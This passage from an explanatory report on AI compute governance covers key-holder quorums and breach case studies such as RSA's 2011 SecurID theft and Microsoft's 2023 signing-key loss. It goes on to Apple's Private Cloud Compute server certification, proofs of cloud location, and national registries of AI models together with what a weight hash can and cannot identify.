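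To refresh the shares, the holders add 5, 10 and 15, which gives 15, 23 and 31. These heights lie on a steeper line that still starts at 7. A thief who stole the first holder's 10 last year and the second holder's 23 this year gets a line that starts at −3 instead of 7, so the two shares are useless together.

This works only for shares of a secret. If a chip just checks that three out of five regulators have signed, a stolen key still works until somebody replaces the matching public key in the chip. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026), a proposal from the company EternaX Labs for guarding digital assets, would have each approver sign with an ordinary key and also contribute a refreshable share. A thief who had collected enough signing keys would still lack the shares. That should help if approvers don't keep their key and share on the same machine.

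### Why key-holders fail together

The percentages in the table depend heavily on the holders being exposed independently of one another. If there is also a 1% chance of something that exposes every holder at once, such as a flaw in a security module they all use, the chance of theft with three of five rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. Adding a sixth or a tenth holder barely changes this, because the flaw would expose them too.

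Shared software is probably the easiest common cause to overlook. Five regulators in five countries who use the same software can all see the same false screen and approve the same bad file. This is why PTI publishes its signing computer's operating system and has Verisign read the digest aloud, so that participants can check something other than the screen. A common employer is more obvious. It can order its staff to sign, and a single intruder in its network may reach all of them. The two agencies that held Clipper's keys had this problem within one government, since both answered to the President.

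PTI has spread control across employers more successfully than across governments, since both of its sites are in the United States. *Signing the root in public* (APNIC, 2025), written by a crypto officer, warns that US government action could keep foreign officers from doing their job. A mailing-list post, *DNSSEC Root Key Signing Key (KSK) for the Domain Name System*, proposes moving one site to a country such as Switzerland or Singapore, and identifies a clause in the contract for running the root as the obstacle. Davies points out that adding sites costs money, gives attackers more places to try, and leaves each site unused for longer between ceremonies, when someone could tamper with it unnoticed.

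Negotiators of an AI chip treaty could not put off the question of governments like this. If the US and China each supplied three holders for a four-of-six quorum, it would be sensible to assume that each country's three always act together. The arrangement would then be a two-of-two quorum in practice, with a high risk of lock-out.

### RSA's token secrets, 2011

In March 2011 the US security company RSA disclosed that hackers had broken into its network. RSA made SecurID tokens, small devices that displayed a changing login code. The token and the customer's server each calculated the code from the time and a secret number called the seed. RSA generated the seeds and kept records matching them to the tokens' serial numbers, so anyone who stole those records could work out a token's codes without having the token.

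WIRED's *The Full Story of the Stunning RSA Hack Can Finally Be Told* attributes the theft to Chinese spies. RSA had tried to isolate its store of seeds, but one server on its internet-connected network was linked to the store through a firewall, and that link made the theft possible.

On 2 June RSA confirmed that attackers had used the stolen information against the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, as IT Pro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) reports. That October RSA's chairman told Congress that the company knew of only one such case. By then it had offered new tokens to "virtually every customer we have". About 40 million tokens were in use, according to eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*. Schwartz's *RSA SecurID Breach Cost $66 Million* (2011) reports that RSA's parent company, EMC, spent that sum on the aftermath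 between April and June.

That is $1.65 for each token in use. If somebody stole a licensing key whose public half was hardwired into AI chips, replacing them would cost about $40,000 each, or $800 million for Fellgate's 20,000 chips.

In *The RSA SecurID Problem* (2011), written the day after the news broke, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin considered what the thieves might have taken. One of the worse possibilities was that a manufacturer might calculate every token's secret from its serial number and a single master secret. A thief with the master secret could then calculate the secret of any token, including ones not yet made. Bellovin stressed that he was not accusing RSA of doing this.

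A chip registry can avoid RSA's mistake by listing only public keys, which a thief can't use to impersonate a chip. Some designs would repeat the mistake, such as Petrie's security blocks without cryptography, which require the licensing authority to keep a copy of 10,000 secret bits for each block. For a million chips with 1,000 such blocks each, the secrets would total 10^13 bits, or 1.25 terabytes, which would fit on a portable hard drive.

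### Microsoft's signing key, 2023

In May and June 2023, intruders read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people who used Microsoft's online mail service. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated for the government, linked them to China in its 2024 report. The intruders took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and got into the mailbox of Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, whose department licenses AI chip exports.

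The intruders had a Microsoft signing key from 2016. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a signed token that the mail service accepts as proof of identity, and the key let the intruders forge these tokens. The key was only supposed to work for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the mail service's checks let the intruders use it to open company and government mailboxes too.

The key should also have been out of use by then. Microsoft had been replacing these keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. Its fear of another outage left it exposed to the misuse of a stolen key. Neither the board nor Microsoft could establish how or when the intruders got the key.

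The forged tokens had valid signatures, so they triggered no alarm in the mail service. The State Department noticed unusual access in its logs, which were more detailed than the standard ones because the department had paid for a higher tier of service. A chip regulator could similarly look for forged licences by having chips attest which licences they had used and checking these attestations against its own records. That would catch a cloud company that had bought forged licences and kept its chips online, but not a smuggler, who would leave the chips disconnected.

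### Oculus's expired certificate, 2018

On 7 March 2018, Oculus Rift virtual-reality headsets stopped working around the world because Oculus, which Facebook owned, had let a certificate expire. The headset's software on users' computers refused to load a file signed with that certificate.

Signed software can keep working after its certificate expires if the developer has added a trusted timestamp, which proves that the file was signed before the expiry. The Oculus file had no timestamp. The failure also blocked the company's automatic updates, so owners had to download the repair themselves the next day. Some had already got their headsets working by setting their computer's clock back. Oculus gave affected customers a $15 store credit.

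The same failure would be much more serious in a data centre than the loss of a day's games. An AI chip that stops when a certificate expires needs a way to accept a new one while stopped. Petrie's firmware design allows for this, since a halted chip can still receive a licence. A chip that relies on expiry dates also needs a clock that its owner cannot set back, or the clock trick would work on it too. Petrie avoids this problem by counting clock cycles instead of days.

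### Separate keys, spare licences and backups

Petrie suggests separate signing keys for different batches of chips. Suppose a regulator splits a million chips into ten batches, each with its own key, and each key has an independent 5% chance of theft. The chance that at least one key is stolen rises from 5% to 40%, but each theft exposes only 100,000 chips. The average number exposed stays at 50,000, but losing control of all million at once becomes extremely unlikely, as long as the ten keys are stored separately.

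Giving each batch of chips its own key protects well against a thief who wants to unlock every chip, and against an accident that destroys a key. It protects much less against smugglers. A smuggler who needs 10,000 chips has to steal only one key, and can then buy chips from that batch. Separate batches might even make smuggling easier, because a smuggler could choose which of ten keys to steal.

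PTI's emergency rule suggests a way to cover long outages without giving every owner or thief a long-lived licence. The regulator would sign spare licences in advance, lock them away and hand them out only during an outage. This would work for Petrie's firmware design, where the licences have predictable numbers, but not for the security blocks, because nobody can sign their random challenges in advance.

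Backups protect against loss, but each copy adds a risk of theft. PTI encrypts the copies and splits the key that opens them among the seven recovery holders. If couriers lose track of a copy while distributing a new key, PTI must treat the new key as compromised and never use it. Discarding the key is practical only because it is not yet in service.

Replacing a key that is in service is slow. PTI published its current root key in January 2025 so that computers around the world could learn it. It put the key into use on 11 October 2026 and will revoke the old one on 11 January 2027, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. Despite this preparation, ICANN received reports of some affected systems. Wessels and Arends explain in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* that an earlier replacement, made in 2023, never entered service because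 its security modules reached the end of their supported life. Under IANA's *Proposal for a Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), the next change, to a different type of key, would run from 2027 to 2029.

Davies has raised the idea of a standby key, which computers would trust in advance in case something happened to the main one. Chip makers could likewise build two public keys into every chip. If a thief destroyed the first private key, the regulator could carry on with the second. If a thief copied the first one, the regulator would also have to tell every chip to stop trusting it. Internet providers want to know when a key is stolen, but a smuggler with forged licences would never pass the message on to the chips.

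### Overseeing the services that check attestations

A chip's attestation is a signed statement. A service, usually called a verifier, has to compare it with the expected values to decide whether the chip is genuine and runs approved software. If a regulator issues licences only to chips that pass, the verifier becomes as sensitive as the signing key. Even if three governments must each sign a licence, whoever controls a verifier that all three rely on can get a doctored chip approved.

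The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Verifier Governance* (2025), a set of rules from an industry group, compares a compromised verifier to a compromised certificate authority. It requires tamper-evident logs that record every change to the verifier's policies and keys, who approved each change, and which policy each decision was based on. The operator must replace any key that might be compromised and should also replace keys at regular intervals, a standard that Microsoft's 2016 key would not have met.

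The Consortium also recommends running several copies of the verifier in different places, so that it is more reliable than the services that depend on it. But copies run by one company from the same code share that company's mistakes. The rules describe a related problem in cloud computing, where a provider that runs the verifier for its own machines could lie to its customers. They suggest using a separate or decentralised verifier, or closely monitoring the provider's verifier. Nvidia would be in much the same position if it verified its own customers' chips for BIS.

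A regulator could instead require approval from two out of three verifiers, each run by a different organisation with its own software. If each were down 0.1% of the time, a single verifier would leave almost nine hours a year without licences. With two of three, the expected outage would be under two minutes a year, provided they failed independently. The remaining weakness would be the chips themselves. Researchers defeated attestation on server processors in 2025 with cheap equipment, and if a smuggler extracts a chip's private key, all three verifiers will receive a valid signature and approve it.

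## Apple's ledger and certificate ceremony for AI servers

Apple already runs a signing ceremony for the AI servers in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service it launched in 2024. When a request is too demanding for an iPhone's chip, the phone sends it to a PCC server, which runs a larger model and returns the answer. Apple promises that nobody else, including its own staff, can read the request. A server that has been tampered with could expose requests, so Apple checks every server before it enters service, and iPhones won't send requests to a server without the resulting certificate.

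### From the factory to the ceremony

The original servers use Apple's own chips. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical post from 2024, workers at the factory list each server's components and take high-resolution images of them. They then seal the server and activate a tamper switch.

When the server reaches a data centre, several Apple teams check it again, comparing data from independent sources, while an observer from outside the company watches. Someone who had swapped a component on the way would have to get past both the inspection and the check against records. Apple aims to make an attack on many servers prohibitively expensive and likely to be discovered, but doesn't call the process foolproof.

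Each certificate is tied to a specific chip. Every server's main chip contains a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor with a unique secret, and Apple certifies keys that depend on that secret. A certificate copied to another server is useless because that server lacks the matching private key.

The accounting firm EY audited the provisioning process, and its June 2026 report includes Apple's description of the ceremony:

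1. A quorum of people from three separate Apple teams has to take part.
2. They confirm that they have an approved version of the toolkit, the program that carries out most of the steps.
3. The toolkit puts every server through five checks. Apple's stated requirements are that it can account for the hardware throughout its life, that the chip is genuine and unaltered, and that the server's configuration meets Apple's published policies.
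4. The toolkit also asks each server for digests of the software it is running and compares them with the approved values in a public log.
5. For each server that passes all five checks, the toolkit prepares a request, and an offline certificate authority signs it.
6. A further control confirms that the authority's hardware security modules have issued no certificates outside the ceremony.

One ceremony may cover thousands of servers. For 3,000 servers, the toolkit would produce 15,000 results, far more than the people in the room could examine. In practice, the three teams are vouching for the toolkit, and a bug that let doctored servers through would get past all three. Apple has made the toolkit easy to test by letting it run a single check on a single server and show which web addresses it queried, so that a person can repeat the check by hand. EY doesn't say how many servers anyone rechecks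 this way.

All the members of the quorum work for Apple, whereas the internet's root key ceremony needs key-holders from outside organisations. The 2024 observer isn't one of the three teams. If Apple had to cancel a ceremony, though, the damage would probably be small, because only new servers would have to wait and those with valid certificates could keep running.

### Why an iPhone refuses an uncertified server

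Suppose an attacker gets a counterfeit server into an Apple data centre and has it offered to an iPhone. The phone checks for a valid certificate, which shows that the hardware went through the ceremony, and for an attestation that matches a software release in Apple's public log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers with both can decrypt it. The counterfeit has no certificate, so it can't read the request even if it intercepts the traffic.

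The phone requires both conditions because each guards against a different attack. A genuine server could run software that secretly saves requests, and a doctored server could falsely report that it was running approved software.

Apple also plans for an attacker who breaks into a certified server. The phone encrypts each request for only a small group of servers, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. If 50 out of 10,000 servers could open any given request, one compromised server could open about 0.5% of requests, and the attacker couldn't choose whose. This defence works for private requests because each one is separate, but it wouldn't protect model weights, which a thief could take from a single chip.

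The certificate doesn't switch the server on. An uncertified PCC server could still do calculations, but no iPhone would send it any work.

### What the auditor examined

EY concluded that Apple's controls were effective from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. EY had reached the same conclusion for the year to 31 July 2025 in an earlier audit, the *2025 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2025), so the two audits together cover 21 months without a gap.

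Apple commissioned the audits, as companies normally do, and professional rules required EY to be independent. EY assessed security, processing integrity and confidentiality, but not the standard's other two categories, availability and privacy. Leaving out privacy looks odd for a service sold mainly on privacy, although confidentiality partly overlaps with it.

More importantly, EY didn't examine the iPhones that are supposed to refuse uncertified servers, or the integrity of Apple's AI services. It also didn't check physical security at Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, which house some of the equipment. Apple reviews those companies' own audit reports once a year instead.

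The audits are good evidence that Apple holds the ceremony and follows its procedures, but much weaker evidence that the procedures would stop a capable spy agency. EY lists persistent, well-resourced attackers among the inherent limits of such controls. Members of the public who read EY's report must also agree not to rely on it.

### Nvidia chips in Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would run some PCC work on Google's cloud, the first time it had used another company's data centres for the service. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) lists the hardware as Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. The design does not use Apple's Secure Enclave, and Apple does not build the servers or guard the data centres.

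The new servers rely partly on confidential computing. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) defines this as protecting data while a computer is using it, inside a hardware-based environment that can attest to its state. This should prevent a cloud company's own software from reading what a customer's program is doing. Apple doesn't trust this protection on its own, and its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two further safeguards.

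The first is an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet. Apple can add entries, but nobody can change or delete old ones without detection. If someone replaced a listed GPU with a doctored one, the new chip's identity should not match the ledger. But as with TSMC's production records, an entry could have been false when it was made. In its announcement, Apple does not explain how it checks new entries or whether outsiders can read them. Microsoft has described a ledger for the hardware in its Azure cloud, and lists firmware tampering and spyware among the risks between factory and data centre.

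Apple's other safeguard is to require at least two independent roots of trust for any component that could leak user data if compromised. A root of trust is the hardware and key at the start of a chain of attestations, which a verifier has to trust without further proof. If Apple requires evidence rooted in Google's Titan chip as well as Intel's attestations, a thief who steals a key and forges the Intel attestations can't get a doctored server accepted with those alone. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* concludes that an attacker would have to compromise more than one vendor. That seems right for stolen keys, but it is less reassuring for physical attacks, because Google has custody of every vendor's chips.

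Later in June, Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reported a talk by Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, who said that attestation covers both the "guest", Apple's virtual machine, and the "host", the software that runs it. In an ordinary confidential-computing service, the customer often has to trust the host without verifying it. Apple and Google wrote the host software for PCC together and made it open source, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla.

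Apple admitted at launch that the Google servers did not yet have all the promised protections and would get them gradually over the summer. Some features were already using those servers by July, when Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* that iPhones had begun asking users for permission. Apple also promised to update its security guide in 2026. ConductAtlas's undated capture of the guide's revised contents includes a chapter on hardware integrity but none named after Google Cloud. Neither audit is evidence about the Google servers, because EY's audit period ended before the June announcement and the system EY describes uses Apple chips.

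### Proving that a server is in a known data centre

Like Nvidia's, Intel's attestation doesn't show where a chip is. A company could promise its customers a server in Google's cloud but run it in a garage, where it could attach equipment to the memory and extract the keys.

Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, propose a second signature to rule this out. It comes from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that records what software a machine loads as it starts. The cloud provider certifies the TPMs in its own machines. The check then has three steps:

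1. The protected program obtains a report on its state, signed with a key that Intel vouches for.
2. It obtains a second report on the same start-up, signed by the TPM.
3. The customer's software checks both signatures and confirms that the measurements in the two reports match.

The machine in the garage fails the check because it has no TPM certified by Google. The company might rent a real Google machine and try to combine its TPM report with the Intel report from the garage. To prevent this, the design locks the TPM's signing key to the measured state of the machine's host software and links the two reports, so reports from different machines don't match. Rezabek and colleagues prove in a formal model that this prevents such combinations, and built a working version on Google machines with Intel processors.

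This method shows that a machine belongs to a particular provider, but the provider's records are needed to tell which building it is in. The signal-delay checks in the debate over the Chip Security Act measure distance instead.

The proof also depends on trusting the data-centre operator. Rezabek and colleagues treat it as a "disinterested" third party, arguing that the harm to its reputation from attacking its own customers would outweigh any gain. That assumption is reasonable for Google when the customer is a small bank, but weaker if a government orders Google to cooperate, a worry that InfoQ quotes from the systems architect Jonathan Sandhu. Google could not hand over requests it cannot decrypt, but the government could force its staff to attack the hardware. Apple spreads requests across servers, which would limit what the staff could get from any one machine.

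### Apple as judge of its own software

Apple says it keeps "complete control" over PCC software, wherever the servers are. Apple can add a release to the log without outside approval, so it alone decides which software iPhones will trust.

The log does constrain Apple, though. If Apple wanted to run spying software on PCC, it would have to list that software in the log or iPhones would reject the servers, and the entry would be permanent evidence. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind an entry, so a harmful release could be in use for weeks before researchers could examine it. Apple also writes the iPhone software that performs the check, and could weaken the check in an update.

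flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a post on a personal blog, complains that Apple's builds are not reproducible, so outsiders cannot confirm that the published source code is what the servers run. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same file that the company runs, so they know the source is the right one. Apple publishes source code for only part of the system. SecurityWeek names four components, including the one that checks the servers' attestations.

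This complaint is fair but a little overstated, because Apple also publishes the compiled software, whose digest has to match the log. Researchers can take that software apart to study what runs, though this is much slower than reading source code. The blog makes a better point when it cites an audit of a similar system at WhatsApp. The security firm Trail of Bits reportedly found eight serious ways to pass attestation there while the measurements were incomplete, which matters because attestation doesn't protect against tampering with anything it doesn't measure.

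*Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Apple paid an outside researcher $150,000 for finding a flaw in the PCC server software. Approved software on a certified server can therefore still be insecure. Users can make a more limited check by exporting a list of the requests their iPhone has sent to PCC, according to SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually*. Outsiders still cannot inspect the factory images or repeat the ceremony, so they depend on Apple and its auditor for both.

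### If a regulator ran the ceremony

Apple owns its original servers and wants them to be genuine. Several parts of its design would work less well for a ministry certifying Fellgate's 20,000 chips, because their owner might prefer to cheat.

The biggest difference is what happens to a server that fails certification. Apple can leave an uncertified server running because iPhones won't send data to it. Fellgate's customers could likewise refuse to send data to uncertified machines, which would hurt its rental business. But Fellgate wouldn't need customers if it wanted to train its own model, and neither would a smuggler. To stop them, the ministry would have to withhold something the chips need, such as an offline licence or the key to a locked model.

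Repairs would also add work, because the ministry would have to inspect and recertify every server Fellgate opened, in case Fellgate had tampered with it. If each server has eight chips and 5% of chips fail each year, Fellgate will need to open about a third of its 2,500 servers annually (1 − 0.95^8), or roughly 840. Inspectors would also need access to the factory to record the original components, and a foreign ministry might not get it.

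Apple can draw its quorum from three of its own teams because the company itself is harmed if they approve a bad server. Fellgate's staff would have no such reason to refuse one, so their signatures would add little assurance. The ministry would need approvals from people who gain nothing when Fellgate's servers pass, and an independent way to check the servers. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes a service that might help with the checking. Intel verifies attestations from Google's cloud so that customers don't have to rely on Google to do it, though Intel would still be judging its own chips.

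Physical access is harder to guard against. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, warns that confidential computing is not secure enough against a hostile administrator making targeted, active attacks. It tells users who face that threat to avoid shared infrastructure run by providers they cannot trust. A regulator can't follow this advice if Fellgate owns the building. Proof of Cloud wouldn't help either, since Fellgate would be certifying its own TPMs.

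The ministry could require Fellgate to put its chips in a data centre run by an operator with no stake in what Fellgate does. That would bring the arrangement much closer to the one Rezabek and colleagues assume, but it would also give more business to the few cloud companies that a regulator is likely to trust. Those companies train large models themselves, so the ministry would have the same problem with their own chips.

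## Registering and approving AI models

Certifying a server shows that the hardware is genuine, but its owner can still load any model onto it. Some governments therefore keep records of the models themselves. China has run a filing system for generative AI services since 2023, and in August 2026 the EU began enforcing a rule that developers must notify it of the largest models. The United States issued an export control on model weights in January 2025 and abandoned it four months later.

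### China, the EU and the abandoned US control

| | China's filing | EU notification | US control on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Training a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations | Sending abroad the unpublished weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Information given | A security assessment and details of the provider and algorithm | An estimate of the training computation and the method behind it | The recipient, destination and intended use |
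| Power to refuse | Yes in practice, before launch | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict a model later | Yes, with a presumption of denial for most non-allied buyers |
| Penalty | Orders to correct or suspend the service, and penalties under other laws | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The usual export penalties, such as twice the value of the deal |

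China calls its system a filing, but officials can use it to keep a service off the market. Sabio (2026), in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide for foreign companies, explains that a public service that could sway opinion must complete a security assessment. A company that develops, fine-tunes or hosts its own model needs a full filing, while one whose app only sends requests to a model that another company has filed can complete a lighter registration. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, add that generative AI products need a separate filing for their algorithms. *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports on the process in Beijing, and a wait that long suggests that officials don't have to accept every filing.

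The number of generative AI services filed in China rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025), and to 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps and functions as of 31 October 2026. It also tells apps to display the name and filing number of the model they use, but an app could easily display one model's number while running another.

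China also polices products already on the market. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products. Some of these may have had a valid filing but broken other rules.

In the EU, a developer needs no permission to train or release a model. The European Commission's *Article 52*, which reproduces the current law, gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission after a model crosses the threshold or after they learn that it will. If Fellgate trained a model on all 20,000 of its H100s at 40% of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 7.9 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the threshold of 10^25 operations in 14.6 days. If Fellgate decided on the run the day training began, its notice would be due on day 14, about half a day before the model crossed the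 threshold.

Fellgate must estimate the computation to within 30%, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). Fellgate can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the extra duties apply while the Commission reviews the argument. The Commission can also designate models that developers failed to report, and must publish a list of the models it considers a systemic risk.

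Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also restrict access to a model (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). It has few staff for this work, with 36 people in its evaluation unit (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. A new whistleblower tool, described in the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), may help to find unreported models.

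The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. A request does not mean that a company has broken the law. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about safety and security, and another for more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, including some from Chinese companies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

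The US control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced. It exempted most transfers to US companies and companies from close allies. It also exempted unpublished models that were less powerful than the best published one, so it would have covered fewer models as published ones improved. Enforcing it would have been much harder than enforcing chip licences, because models are easy to move. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send on a one-gigabit connection.

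### Two designs for a national registry

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, was an early proposal for a model registry. The registry would cover models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Developers would confidentially tell the government about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the weights or data files.

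The proposal would also make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, so a bank renting a model would ask the developer for proof of registration. Hadfield and colleagues distinguish registration from licensing, but they would let the registrar deregister developers who file deceptive or inadequate information, making their models unlawful to use. The registrar could therefore shut down a developer's business, even if it had to accept every honest application.

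McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) proposed a fuller design in *AI Model Registries*. Hadfield is one of the paper's four authors, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on it, so it develops the Carnegie idea rather than providing independent support for it. McKernon and colleagues would ideally select models by testing their capabilities, but they considered the tests available in 2024 inadequate. They would instead set separate thresholds for number of weights, training computation and amount of training data, just above the levels of the best models of the time. They warn that a model built for a risky field such as biotechnology can be dangerous even if it falls below all three thresholds.

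A registry entry would identify the developer and give the model's size, training computation, data sources, general architecture and hardware. It would also describe the model's functions, whether its weights are open, how the developer protects it, how it performed in tests and how the developer monitors it after release.

To limit the work, developers would mostly report information they already have. They could group similar models into a family and keep full entries for only the most capable ones. Twice a year they would update each entry or confirm it was still correct. The registry would not set safety standards or grant licences. Developers who failed to register would face fines based on their turnover, and business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it.

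Thresholds like these go out of date. Models that were at the frontier in September 2024 are far behind it now, so a registry with fixed thresholds would fill up with models that nobody is worried about. The EU has the same problem, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission must adjust the 10^25 figure when technology requires it.

### Proposals to block risky models

McKernon and colleagues rejected licensing in 2024 partly because safety tests and standards were immature. By contrast, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in its 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing too quickly for disclosure alone to be enough. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's June framework would let the US government block or delay deployments that posed catastrophic risks.

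On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules for developers to follow before releasing a model, and in some cases before training it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists the main elements. Developers would have to assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could then block them. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees. Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help train the next one, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait, and that Anthropic already waits 14 days, except for safety work.

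Blocking a model at the training stage would be much more practical than recalling it afterwards. Fellgate's 20,000 chips would need about 146 days to perform 10^26 operations, which would give officials time to act, whereas a thief could copy the finished model in an afternoon. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so a regulator would have to rely on forecasts from earlier and smaller models, which the developer would know far more about.

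thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports risk assessments but doubts that anyone can write a requirement that a reluctant company could not game. The post also argues that companies have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised. That leaves the regulator dependent on the developer's account at the point where it has to decide.

The Frontier Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump has dismissed the industry's calls for a slowdown. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills on advanced AI failed while more modest ones became law. Some members of Congress, including Representative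 Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, think these measures are too weak. Casar and Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

### Fine-tuned, open and in-house models

Suppose Fellgate trains a model with 10^26 operations, and a customer fine-tunes a copy, which means training it a little further on new data. The customer uses 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the original amount. In China it would need its own filing to offer the result to the public. In the EU it becomes responsible for a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original computation, or about 3.3 × 10^25 operations. That is over 300 times what it used, and more than three times the threshold for a large model trained from scratch. (If the customer can't find out how much computation the original took, the limit is a third of 10^25.)

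Computation is a poor measure of danger in this case because removing a model's safety training takes very little computation. The US control would presumably have covered the customer's copy, since the copy's total training still exceeds 10^26 operations.

If Fellgate does the fine-tuning itself, EU law treats the result as the same model, however much computation the fine-tuning uses, as Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, adds the computation from a developer's later training to the original total. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations would therefore cross the bill's 10^26 threshold after another 2 × 10^25.

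The US control would not have applied to weights posted online for anyone to download, because US export law generally does not cover published material. A US developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one Indian company, but not to publish them. The EU exempts open models from some paperwork, unless they count as a systemic risk. In China, any company that hosts a downloaded model as a service for the public has to file it.

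A model that only its developer uses is the easiest to miss. Sabio says China's filing generally doesn't cover tools for a company's own employees. The EU's definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. However, the Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. The rules therefore apply if Fellgate uses its model to decide who gets a loan, but if the model only helps to design the next one, Fellgate could plausibly call that research.

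McKernon and colleagues' registry would also miss models used only in-house, because it requires registration only before public deployment. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* criticises a US evaluation bill for a similar omission. Amodei's waiting period is aimed at in-house use, but someone would still have to find out that the model exists, and the evaluators inside the company seem the most likely to do so.

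### What a hash can identify

Chips are made with an ID in their silicon, but a model is only a long list of numbers, and every copy works as well as the original. Fellgate could add a serial number to the file, but anyone who had the file could delete the serial number without affecting the model.

The closest substitute is a cryptographic hash, the same kind of short digest that a digital signature uses. An inspector can hash a file in Fellgate's data centre and compare the result with the hash in the registry. If they match, the files are identical for all practical purposes, because nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash under a modern method. The registry never needs the weights. It also doesn't need the random number that Cankaya suggested for TSMC's chip records, because nobody could guess 500 billion weights and check them against the hash.

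But a mismatch shows only that the files are not identical. If Fellgate changes one weight from 0.51 to 0.52, the file gets a completely different hash, with no sign that the two versions are related. Storing the weights with fewer digits has the same effect.

An owner can even change the hash without changing the model's behaviour. For example, a tiny model might calculate two internal values, a and b, and output 2a + 3b. If the owner swaps their order in the file, the model calculates 3b + 2a, which gives the same answer, but the file has a different hash. A layer with 1,000 such values has about 4 × 10^2567 possible orders, and practically every one would give a new hash.

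A hash can help an owner prove that a model is registered, but it doesn't help an inspector find a disguised one. The inspector also needs evidence that the chips are running the hashed file, which requires attestation or sealed chips that accept only approved models. A customer who uses the model over the internet sees only its answers, so they can't compute its hash.

A registrar could recognise a fine-tuned copy by comparing its weights with the original's, but the Carnegie proposal deliberately keeps weights out of the registry. The registrar could instead ask both models the same questions. Similar answers would suggest a common origin, though two developers who trained on similar data might also produce similar models.

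### Entry barriers, secrecy and political control

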